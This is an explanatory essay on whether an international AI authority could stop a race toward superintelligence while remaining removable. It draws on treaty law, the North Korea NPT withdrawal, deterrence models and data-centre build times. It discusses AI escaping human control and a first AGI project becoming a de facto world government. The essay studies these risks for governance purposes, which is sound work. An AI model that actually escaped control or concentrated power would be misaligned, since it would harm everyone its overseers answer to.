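# Can a Global AI Authority Be Both Removable and Able to Stop an AI Race?

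## A global AI authority and the problem of removing it

A global AI authority is a body that states would set up to make and enforce binding limits on AI development worldwide. No such body exists. Several proposals would create something like one, mainly to prevent a race among states and companies that could produce AI nobody can control. If states gave a body enough power to stop such a race, it is unclear whether they could later take that power back.

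Suppose that eighty states have joined such an authority and agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size. One member, a rich state with large data centres on its own soil, announces that it will leave the agreement and train a system well over the limit. Its government says that the limit is out of date, that the inspectors favour a rival, and that the new system will help cure diseases. The authority must either stop this state or let it leave.

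If the authority lets a state leave, other members that held back only because everyone else did will no longer have a reason to, and the agreement may not last the year. If the authority stops it, by cutting off its chips or in the last resort by destroying its data centres, every member learns that it cannot leave against the authority's will. That is reassuring so long as the authority is in the right, but the departing state's complaints about it might be true. A state that leaves to build something dangerous can give the same reasons as one that leaves because the authority has gone bad, and the means that stop the first will also stop the second. To stop a race, the authority must be able to prevent states from leaving, and that power may make it impossible to remove.

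### What it takes to train an advanced model

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. They start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, feed in text and other data, and run a program that repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. The result is opaque even to the people who made it. This opacity is central to the case for a ban that Miotti (2026) makes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a ban. Training needs chips, data centres to house and power them, researchers, and algorithms, which are the methods the program uses to adjust the numbers.

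The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, says in its *Summary* of a draft treaty that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, the earliest being OpenAI's GPT-4. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that rate, sixteen chips, about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, would take some fifty years to perform 10²⁵ operations, while 25,000 chips would take twelve days. So a state that wants to train a model of this size in a reasonable time has to build on an industrial scale.

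Industry on that scale depends on very few suppliers and is hard to hide. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning that it has so few suppliers that they can cut others off. The data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Miotti reports that the Federation of American Scientists used publicly available images to follow the growth of one data centre in the United Arab Emirates through 2024 and 2025.

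Researchers and algorithms are harder to monitor. People can carry ideas in their heads or in small files, and a better algorithm reaches the same result with fewer operations. If improvements cut the operations needed a thousandfold, the sixteen university chips would finish in about eighteen days instead of fifty years, and satellites could not detect them. Miotti thinks the resources needed to build superintelligence may shrink too far within a few years for monitoring to work. For the same reason, MIRI wants limits on some kinds of research as well as on chips. An authority's limit would therefore get harder to enforce each year, and the authority would probably ask for wider powers over time, which matters for anyone who hopes to take those powers away later.

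### Why states might race toward something they fear

Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Opinions about its consequences differ widely. MIRI holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with current methods. President Trump has called the threat to human existence a "hoax" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

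A government need not share Trump's view to race. MIRI describes a coordination problem: no state gains from machines that escape control, but AI brings real benefits, and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Give a state 10 points if it gets superintelligence first and −10 if its rival does. Give it −100 if the system escapes control, whoever built it, and 0 if nobody builds one. Let p be the chance of losing control. A state that races alone is sure to finish first, and if both race each has an even chance. The state can then expect:

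- 10(1 − p) − 100p if it races alone
- −10(1 − p) − 100p if it holds back while the rival races
- −100p if both race

The disaster term, −100p, appears in both of the last two lines, so it cancels out. Once a state is sure that its rival will build the AI anyway, racing is better than holding back by 10(1 − p), however much the state fears disaster. Its best choice when the rival holds back depends on p.

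| What the state does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, p = 20% | 0 | −28 |
| Races, p = 20% | −12 | −20 |
| Holds back, p = 5% | 0 | −14.5 |
| Races, p = 5% | 4.5 | −5 |

If states put the danger at 20 per cent, each prefers to hold back provided that the other does too, so they might need little more from an authority than trustworthy information that their rivals are holding back. If they put it at 5 per cent, each does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced (0 each, against −5 each if both race). Information alone will not stop these states from racing, because they have a motive to cheat even when everybody else complies. That motive disappears once the estimated danger rises above about 9 per cent.

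The model assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which is doubtful, since competition makes people hurry and skip tests. If a second racer pushed the risk from 20 per cent to anything above 28, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that was already racing. The model also leaves out that governments do not know p and disagree about it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", an account of the contest that ignores p.

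### Too weak to stop a race, or too strong to end

An authority could fail because it is too weak to stop a defector, meaning any state, inside or outside the agreement, that develops AI the agreement forbids. It might collect reports and protest while the defector finishes its work. Most treaties survive some cheating, but a ban on superintelligence might not, because its supporters believe that a single system that escapes control endangers every country. An authority that restrained nine out of ten racing states would still have failed at its main task.

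A global AI authority could also fail by being too strong. If it could shut down any large data centre on Earth, it could keep its limits in place long after the danger had passed, or use them to protect the lead of the states that founded it. Even with good intentions, its experts might set the limit in the wrong place and refuse to reconsider, and no country would be free to try another approach. The risk would be greater if the authority had its own advanced AI. One note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a research collection on whether governments should develop advanced AI together, argues that if progress became fast enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals human reasoning) could become "a de facto world government" without anyone having planned it.

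People who take one of these fears seriously often take the other seriously too. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned the Security Council about catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI systems and concentration of power, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). An authority that prevented loss of control by concentrating power would replace one of these threats with another. Both failures might be permanent, so it is hard to treat either as safe to risk.

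The severity of the dilemma depends on what the authority does, and proposals fall into three groups. Some would create a body of inspectors so that states can check one another's AI and their promises about it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council for such verification systems. Others would create a body that forbids certain AI development. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, bars its members from developing superintelligence and from AI training above a set size. A third group would create a joint project that also builds advanced AI, such as the US-led venture that Forethought models on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Inspectors would have little power to resist the abolition of their own body, so the fear of an irremovable authority applies mainly to the other two types.

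### The situation in December 2026

Governments are a long way from creating any of these. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conceded in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of the MIRI draft, that the political will for it did not yet exist. A year later the United States is openly hostile to the idea. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In the same speech he announced that the US government would now call the technology "super intelligence" (AFP, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). Statements from Washington about "superintelligence" are therefore easy to misread, since they may refer to AI in general. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios,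 told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, contrast his remark with pleas for safeguards from Amodei and from Sam Altman of OpenAI.

China sounds more willing. Its representative at the same meeting, Fu Cong, called AI a shared asset for all humanity and warned against great powers that use their lead to pursue "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). But a speech supporting shared governance commits a country to little. When leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures that September, neither China nor the United States joined them, as Roytburg noted.

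The United States and China have reached a modest agreement on AI, and only with each other. At a summit in Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to tell the other. The two governments also used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

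Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that American laboratories must keep their lead over China's. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. It is thus already using the chokepoints to help its own side in the race. The two presidents expect to meet next in mid-December, at the G20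 summit in Miami.

The United Nations gives states a place to discuss AI and a source of advice about it. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and in September Secretary-General António Guterres used one of the panel's reports to ask for more oversight and for "responsible pacing" of AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Britain, which takes over the G20 next year, wants to use its presidency to work toward a single set of global standards, but standards would not settle who stops a state that ignores them.

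The nearest thing to a legal ban on superintelligence is a national bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress in September. It has not become law. The bill would forbid superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly, including AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press, in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans then controlled. The Democrats have since won the midterm elections,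 but Trump could still veto the bill.

Even if it passed, the act would bind people and companies subject to American law. For the rest of the world, it would only set a US policy of seeking agreements and using tools such as export controls. Casar told Roll Call that some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without a matching international agreement. Their objection corresponds to the right-hand column of the table above, where a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result.

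## What it means for an authority to be removable

An authority is removable if states can in practice end its power over them, whether or not they have a legal right to. A single state might leave while the authority continues to govern the others (exit). The members might end or replace the authority through its own procedures (dismissal). Or a coalition might end it despite its resistance (overthrow).

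| | Exit | Dismissal | Overthrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One government | Members, under the authority's rules | A coalition, perhaps with outsiders |
| How many | One | Whatever the rules require, from one to all | Enough to defeat the authority and its defenders |
| How fast | The notice period, often 3 to 12 months | The time it takes to call and win a vote | As long as the struggle lasts |
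| Main cost | Lost benefits, possible sanctions | A gap until something replaces the authority | Blockade or war |
| Who resists | The authority and the remaining members | Members that want to keep it | The authority's forces and allies |

An authority can be removable in one way but not in others. Any state may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement by which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, on three months' notice. Ending the treaty for everyone would take the consent of all its parties, about 190 states. Voters can replace an elected national government, but no household can opt out of its laws while staying in the country. A dictatorship that allows neither opting out nor replacement by voters may still fall to a revolt.

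A state's legal right to leave an authority is also different from its practical ability to leave. Finke's (2026) study of how an AI agreement might end, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the UN Charter has no termination clause. But the UN has no army of its own to stop a state from leaving. Conversely, a state with an undisputed right to leave may be unable to use it because its economy depends on the other members.

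### What treaty law allows by default

The default rules for leaving or ending a treaty come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw, or the parties may end the treaty, either as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no clause on withdrawal or termination, Article 56 bars a state from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

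Article 62 lets a state withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state may not rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke thinks an AI agreement would most likely meet these conditions if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That is doubtful, because negotiators who had discussed this danger could hardly call it unforeseen.

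A state can escape its obligations more easily if another state breaches the treaty. Under Article 60, if one party's serious violation radically changes the position of every other party, each of them may suspend the treaty for itself. A serious violation of a superintelligence ban would probably have this effect, so a single defector could give all the other members a lawful reason to stop complying.

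Dismissal is much harder under the default rules, since one loyal member can keep the authority in place by withholding its consent. Even many exits may not end the authority, because Article 55 provides that a treaty does not end merely because its membership has fallen below the number that first brought it into force. Founders can choose an easier rule. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, notice from any one party was enough to end the treaty for all parties once its minimum term had run.

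### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw when, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests in danger. The state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

Much of this wording comes from the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests above ground. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) recount in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that Britain and the United States wanted a list of acceptable reasons, such as another party's violation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted each state to be free to judge its own interests, and the phrase "extraordinary events" was the compromise. The NPT's negotiators, who included Bunn and Timerbaev, then added the notice to the Security Council and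 the statement of reasons. In their view, these additions allow the Council and the other parties to judge whether the reasons are good enough.

In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Kirgis (2003) reads the clause more permissively. A state only has to decide that such events threaten it, and the treaty contains no procedure for testing its good faith. The text supports this reading. But Kirgis accepts that the Council, a body outside the treaty, could treat a withdrawal, together with what the state does next, as a threat to peace and impose sanctions under the UN Charter, unless a permanent member used its veto.

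North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. The inspectors soon concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, than it had reported. They asked to look at other sites nearby, but the government refused and announced on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the treaty. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2011), it cited the inspectors' demand and a US–South Korean military exercise that it called a nuclear war rehearsal. Bunn and Timerbaev find both reasons inadequate. The exercise had taken place many times before, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991.

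The Security Council never ruled on the matter. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, most of its members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China would not agree. The Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. North Korea declined, but it opened talks with the United States and suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect.

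The dispute over inspections continued, and in 1994 North Korea left the IAEA. Kirgis points out that it was still a party to the NPT and still had to accept inspections. The United States was preparing to attack North Korea's reactor when former President Jimmy Carter met Kim Il Sung, the country's leader, that June and found him willing to negotiate. The resulting Agreed Framework froze the plutonium programme for nearly a decade.

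That arrangement broke down after American officials said in 2002 that North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that 89 days of its notice had already run in 1993, so only one remained. Most observers expected the withdrawal to take effect on 10 April, three months after the new announcement, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003). The Council discussed the case on 9 April, although China and Russia objected to its involvement, and took no action.

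When the treaty's parties met that spring, they could not agree on whether North Korea was still one of them. The treaty's depositaries, Russia, Britain and the United States, disagreed too, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*. The chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, avoided a debate by taking custody of North Korea's nameplate. NTI's *Second NPT PrepCom* adds that the nameplate stayed in the conference room but was not displayed with those of the parties. The question was still open seven years later, when the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) listed it among the concerns for that year's review of the treaty. Finke reports that many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as in violation. In May 2026, North Korea's UN envoy repeated that the treaty does not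 bind his country, according to CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

The legal uncertainty has had little effect on what North Korea could do. It tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and the Council responded each time with sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Because the sanctions were based on the Charter and punished the tests rather than the withdrawal, leaving the NPT gave no protection against them. North Korea has now carried out six tests and probably has dozens of warheads.

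North Korea was thus able to leave on its own within three months, and its rulers were willing to accept the consequences. It had two advantages that Article X does not provide. Bunn and Rhinelander note that it had copied its reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it largely from its own uranium mines, so foreign suppliers had little leverage over it. China also protected it in the Council. A state without a powerful ally or its own industry would have had the same legal right to withdraw but would have found it much harder to use.

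### Removal as a coordination problem

Dismissal and overthrow usually require many states to act together, and each must decide without being sure what the others will do. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) analyses the same difficulty among citizens who want to restrain a ruler. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) turns Weingast's model into a game with simple payoffs, which also fits an authority facing two blocs of states, A and B. When the authority abuses a bloc, the bloc loses 6 points and the authority gains 3, because half of what it takes is wasted. The abuse fails only if both blocs challenge it. A bloc that challenges loses c points whether or not the challenge succeeds.

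Suppose the authority abuses both blocs. A bloc that submits loses 6 points. A bloc that resists loses c points, plus the same 6 if the other bloc stays out. If it puts the chance of the other's help at q, its expected loss from resisting is c + 6(1 − q), which is less than 6 only when q is greater than c/6. When c is 1, the bloc will resist if it thinks the chance of help is better than one in six. When c is 5, that chance must be better than five in six, and when c is more than 6, the bloc will submit even if it is certain of an ally.

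The authority can do even better by abusing only A and passing 1 of its 3 points to B. B would lose that point and c if it joined A in resisting, so it submits. A cannot win alone, so it submits too. A global AI authority could win support this way by offering lenient inspections or a larger allowance of chips.

Repeated dealings may help the blocs resist, because B can help A today so that A will help B tomorrow. But the authority can also look ahead and make B its next victim if B resists. When Cason and Mui tested this in a laboratory, repeated play reduced abuse, but leaders still tried to divide their subjects at least half the time. Subjects who had received favours resisted more often when the leader could not identify who had resisted before. Letting subjects exchange private messages cut abuse substantially, and the message that mattered most was the favoured subject's stated intention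 to resist. A laboratory game with two subjects is weak evidence about governments, but it gives some reason to want secret ballots and channels between members that the authority cannot monitor.

States must also agree on what counts as abuse. Weingast argues that limits on rulers last only when rulers see respecting them as in their own interest, which they will if they expect a breach to unite their subjects. A breach can unite them only if everyone can recognize it. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* therefore puts clear public limits first among the conditions for a constitution that enforces itself. If the rules forbade the authority to exempt any member from inspection, a secret exemption would be a clear violation once it came out, but a complaint that the training limit is out of date, like that of the departing state in the opening example, is a matter of opinion. Many disputes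 with an AI authority would probably also be matters of opinion, and its own inspectors would hold much of the evidence.

Favoured supporters sometimes change sides. Weingast, quoted on the economics website Econlib, describes the American election of 1800, when enough Federalist voters came to see their party's use of power as illegitimate and voted President John Adams out. They could do this by casting a ballot, so c in the model was very small.

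### Borderline cases

Suppose any member may resign from an authority on a month's notice, but the authority will destroy any data centre above its limit, whoever owns it. A state that resigns loses its vote but is still subject to the limit, the rule that matters most, so it has not exited in any useful sense. Under ordinary treaty law, an agreement creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. But Bunn and Rhinelander think the Security Council could order the use of force to stop a state that had left the NPT from doing what the treaty forbids. If so, the NPT would be close to the case described above.

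An authority meant to stop every defector has to close off exit at least this far, whether with bombs or by milder means, and states could then remove it only by dismissal or overthrow. Losing the option to leave also affects members that never wanted to use it. In the model of federations in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast 1997), the central government takes more from its members as leaving becomes harder, and it takes more from some than from others.

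An authority might be removable only by a vote of its own council. That vote is worthless if the authority picks the council's members. Even with an honest council, the authority could avoid dismissal by keeping enough member states content. If there are eighty members and dismissal takes two-thirds of them, 54 must vote in favour, so 27 contented states can prevent it. Under the default rule of unanimous consent, one is enough. Even a successful vote ends the authority only if its officials, and whoever commands its forces, obey the result.

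The hardest case is an authority that states could defeat, but only in a ruinous war. Here c is larger than the harm most abuses would do. States might fight an authority that had begun to conquer them, but they would put up with decades of unfair limits or favouritism, and its leaders would know this. Such an authority is therefore removable only if it becomes a tyranny. Even that may not last, since its forces could grow until no coalition could defeat them.

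## What makes a threat against racing states credible

How much power an authority needs depends on what it takes to dissuade a state from racing. Consider a government that is deciding whether to break the limit. Let q be its chance of reaching the forbidden AI before anyone stops it, G its expected gain if it succeeds, and L its loss if the authority stops it. On average, racing earns it qG − (1 − q)L, so the threat deters it when

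qG < (1 − q)L, which is the same as q < L/(G + L).

If the prize G is 100 and the penalty L is 20, the authority deters this government only when q, the chance that a violator is not stopped, is below 20/120, or one in six. So when the prize is five times the penalty, an authority that stops four violators out of five will not deter this government, because q is still one in five. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

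The government estimates all three quantities itself, so a ruler who overrates his engineers or the secrecy of his data centres may race even when an outsider would think he had no chance.

### Punishment and denial

An authority can try to change either side of this inequality. Punishment, which penalizes a violator afterwards, raises L. Denial, which prevents the violation from succeeding (for example by withholding chips), lowers q.

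Punishment alone works well when a violation is unlikely to succeed. As the chance of success, q, rises, the necessary penalty grows quickly, and it grows fastest if a successful violator escapes punishment. The table shows the penalty that would just cancel the expected gain, with G fixed at 100.

| Chance of success (q) | Penalty needed if only failures pay | Penalty needed if winners pay too |
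|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 10 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 900 | 90 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 99 |

For most weapons, the right-hand column is closer to the truth. North Korea built a nuclear bomb and has been under sanctions ever since. A state that controlled a superintelligence, however, might be able to overcome the sanctions or defeat whoever imposed them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the race to artificial general intelligence, which offers no credible second strike, with the nuclear standoff, in which a country that struck first had to expect retaliation.

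Milder penalties might also fail to deter states. Finke assumes that the main penalty for violating an AI agreement would be damage to a state's reputation, but adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain. How serious these problems are depends on how large and sudden the winner's lead would be. If the first superintelligence gave the state that owned it only a modest advantage, other states could still punish that state.

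Denial avoids the problem because it acts before anyone has won. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of two rival blocs, in which the most stable agreement is the one where defecting first improves a bloc's chance of winning the race the least. An agreement that relies on verification alone may look weak by this test, since its members could defect suddenly. States could also lower one another's chances by threatening to sabotage AI projects, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts among the promising forms of deterrence, despite the danger of military escalation. However, denial requires more from members than punishment does. An authority can punish after a violation, but to deny success it needs some control over everyone's chips or data centres in advance, including those of states that have done nothing wrong.

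### Iklé's question

Arms controllers faced a version of this problem in the first years of nuclear negotiations, when they focused mostly on detecting violations. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought they were neglecting what would happen next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for the RAND Corporation, he examined the possibility that the risk of detection deters nobody unless the consequences outweigh the gains. His central warning in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", was that a violator will go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

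Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. He expected political and economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He doubted that sanctions would last, since the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies, and he thought they would achieve little without military measures behind them.

Some of these military measures would be merely restorative, putting both sides where they would have been without the agreement. Iklé thought this a poor deterrent, because a cheater might reason that it would gain if it wasn't caught and be no worse off if it was. Punitive measures would go further, for instance an arms build-up that left the violator weaker than before. They demand what he called a double sacrifice from the injured states, which must pay for more weapons and also risk a fiercer arms race.

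His argument against restorative measures is too strong if the cheater values the agreement itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development between two powers in which the only response to cheating is to restart the race. Gan's illustrative payoffs for each power are 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. A power that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if there is no response and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. Using these values for G and L in the condition above gives q < 1.5/2.2, or about 68 per cent. A rival that catches a third of violations in time can therefore deter this power just by ending the agreement.

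That is weak protection against a catastrophe. As Gan points out, a breakout attempted at this threshold would still succeed about two times in three. A badly informed government might try, and with superintelligence a single success could cause a disaster. Keeping the chance of success below 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example is more than three times what either power would agree to pay for.

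### States that expect to die by winning

Some supporters of a ban think that threats would rarely be necessary. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a state has no reason to race if it understands that superintelligence would kill everyone, itself included. It suggests that people who worry about defectors are picturing leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of death. Leaders who thought death nearly certain would want to join a treaty and help enforce it.

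In the deterrence condition, such a state has a negative G. With the first section's toy numbers, G is negative when the chance of losing control is above about 9 per cent. Above that level, no penalty is needed to deter the state if it compares racing with a world in which nobody builds the AI.

The argument may fail at that proviso, since a state may expect a rival to build the AI whatever the state itself does. Some leaders of AI companies already reason like this. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization and has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent, yet his company builds some of the most advanced models. Their choices show that people can take the danger seriously and still race, although both men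 run companies rather than states.

A government could also accept that superintelligence means death and still want to break the limit. Scher and colleagues would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They chose this threshold conservatively because nobody knows where the danger begins, and many existing models exceed it. A state might train a model ten times over the limit for its army or its economy, confident that the model would fall well short of superintelligence. G is positive for this state, so the authority would need a threat to deter it.

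### What formal models say about fear and racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal treatment of such races, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random skill level and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, its maximum, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

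If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, all of them settle on the same level of safety. When skill ranges from 0 to 1, that level is 1/(en) for n teams, or full safety if en is 1 or less. If everybody knows everybody's skill, the best team always wins, but it cuts its safety further the closer the second team is. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Skills unknown | Skills known to all |
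|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when states know how advanced their rivals' AI is, which is awkward for an authority built around inspection. Trustworthy information helped in the first section's toy calculation, but that information was about whether a rival was holding back. Inspectors might therefore do better to report only whether a state has complied, and not how advanced its AI is.

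In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams cannot stop, and a disaster is never worse than defeat by a hated rival. Later models relax one or both assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose between safe work and faster, unsafe work, but only the unsafe developer bears the risk, so the model fits ordinary AI products better than superintelligence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from that catastrophe can exceed the value of victory. If both states fear it enough, both pause without any threat. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, each state may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the laggard races on because it sees a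 chance to overtake.

An authority would need little force when both states want to pause, though it might have to give them reason to trust each other. It would need a real threat against two evenly matched states that are not very afraid of losing control, and against a state that has fallen behind. Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements and opinion polls that this fear is rising, but that is indirect evidence about governments, which do not always share their voters' fears.

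The models disagree on whether fear of disaster discourages racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high shared risk rules out perpetual racing, while hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the cost of disaster has no effect on when a player deploys its AI, because waiting does not reduce the chance of disaster. The cost also cancelled out in the first section for a state that was sure its rival would race. The disagreement is therefore over whether one state's restraint makes the world safer. If a state thinks it does, fear can do much to keep it from racing. Otherwise, the authority must rely on punishment and denial.

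### Breakout time

Denial succeeds only if it comes soon enough. Breakout time is the time a defector needs to get from its violation to the forbidden AI capability. Within that time, the authority must detect the violation, decide what to do and do it:

detection + decision + action < breakout time.

If the defector has to build a new data centre, construction makes up much of its breakout time. Finke (2026) cites build times of about 4 months for the fastest large AI data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site, which would use roughly as much power as a million American homes. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI data centres through satellite images and company documents, has since published newer figures.

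Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes the build that set the record of about 4 months. Work on the site, a former Electrolux building in Memphis, began on 24 April 2024. By 2 September, 131 days later, it held the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The 12-month figure matches the plan for a second Memphis site, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), but that site took somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* says land was cleared there on 28 February 2025 and estimates the power available to the computers as follows:

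| Date | Power for computers | Time since work began |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | about 8 months |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | about 13 months |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | about 15½ months |

A whole site typically draws about 1.3 times the power its computers use, so Colossus 2 probably passed one gigawatt between April and June, 13 to 15½ months after work began. Other gigawatt sites in Epoch AI's 2025 survey took, or were due to take, up to 3.6 years.

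These times come from a rich company that could buy whatever it needed. Most American builders need 18 to 24 months just to build a data centre's shell, and they wait an average of four years for power (Lovely, 2026, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*). The owners of Colossus 2 avoided the wait for power by installing gas turbines across the state border. A defector cut off from foreign suppliers would probably be slower than they were, unless it had stockpiled chips and turbines. The cooling equipment would also make a large site hard to hide.

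A state that already has a large data centre can skip construction. At the rate given in the first section, 100,000 H100 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips over nine months, but it would take the chips now at Colossus 2 only about 26 days. Nobody knows how large a run the dangerous capability would need, so such a state's breakout time could be anything from days to years. An authority could count on a breakout time of months only if it had already dismantled the existing data centres or taken control of them. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

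The authority's own response might be slow. When North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, the Security Council waited 89 days to discuss it and then did nothing. If a defector had started building a data center on the day of such an announcement, as fast as Colossus 1 was built, it would have been two-thirds finished when the discussion began.

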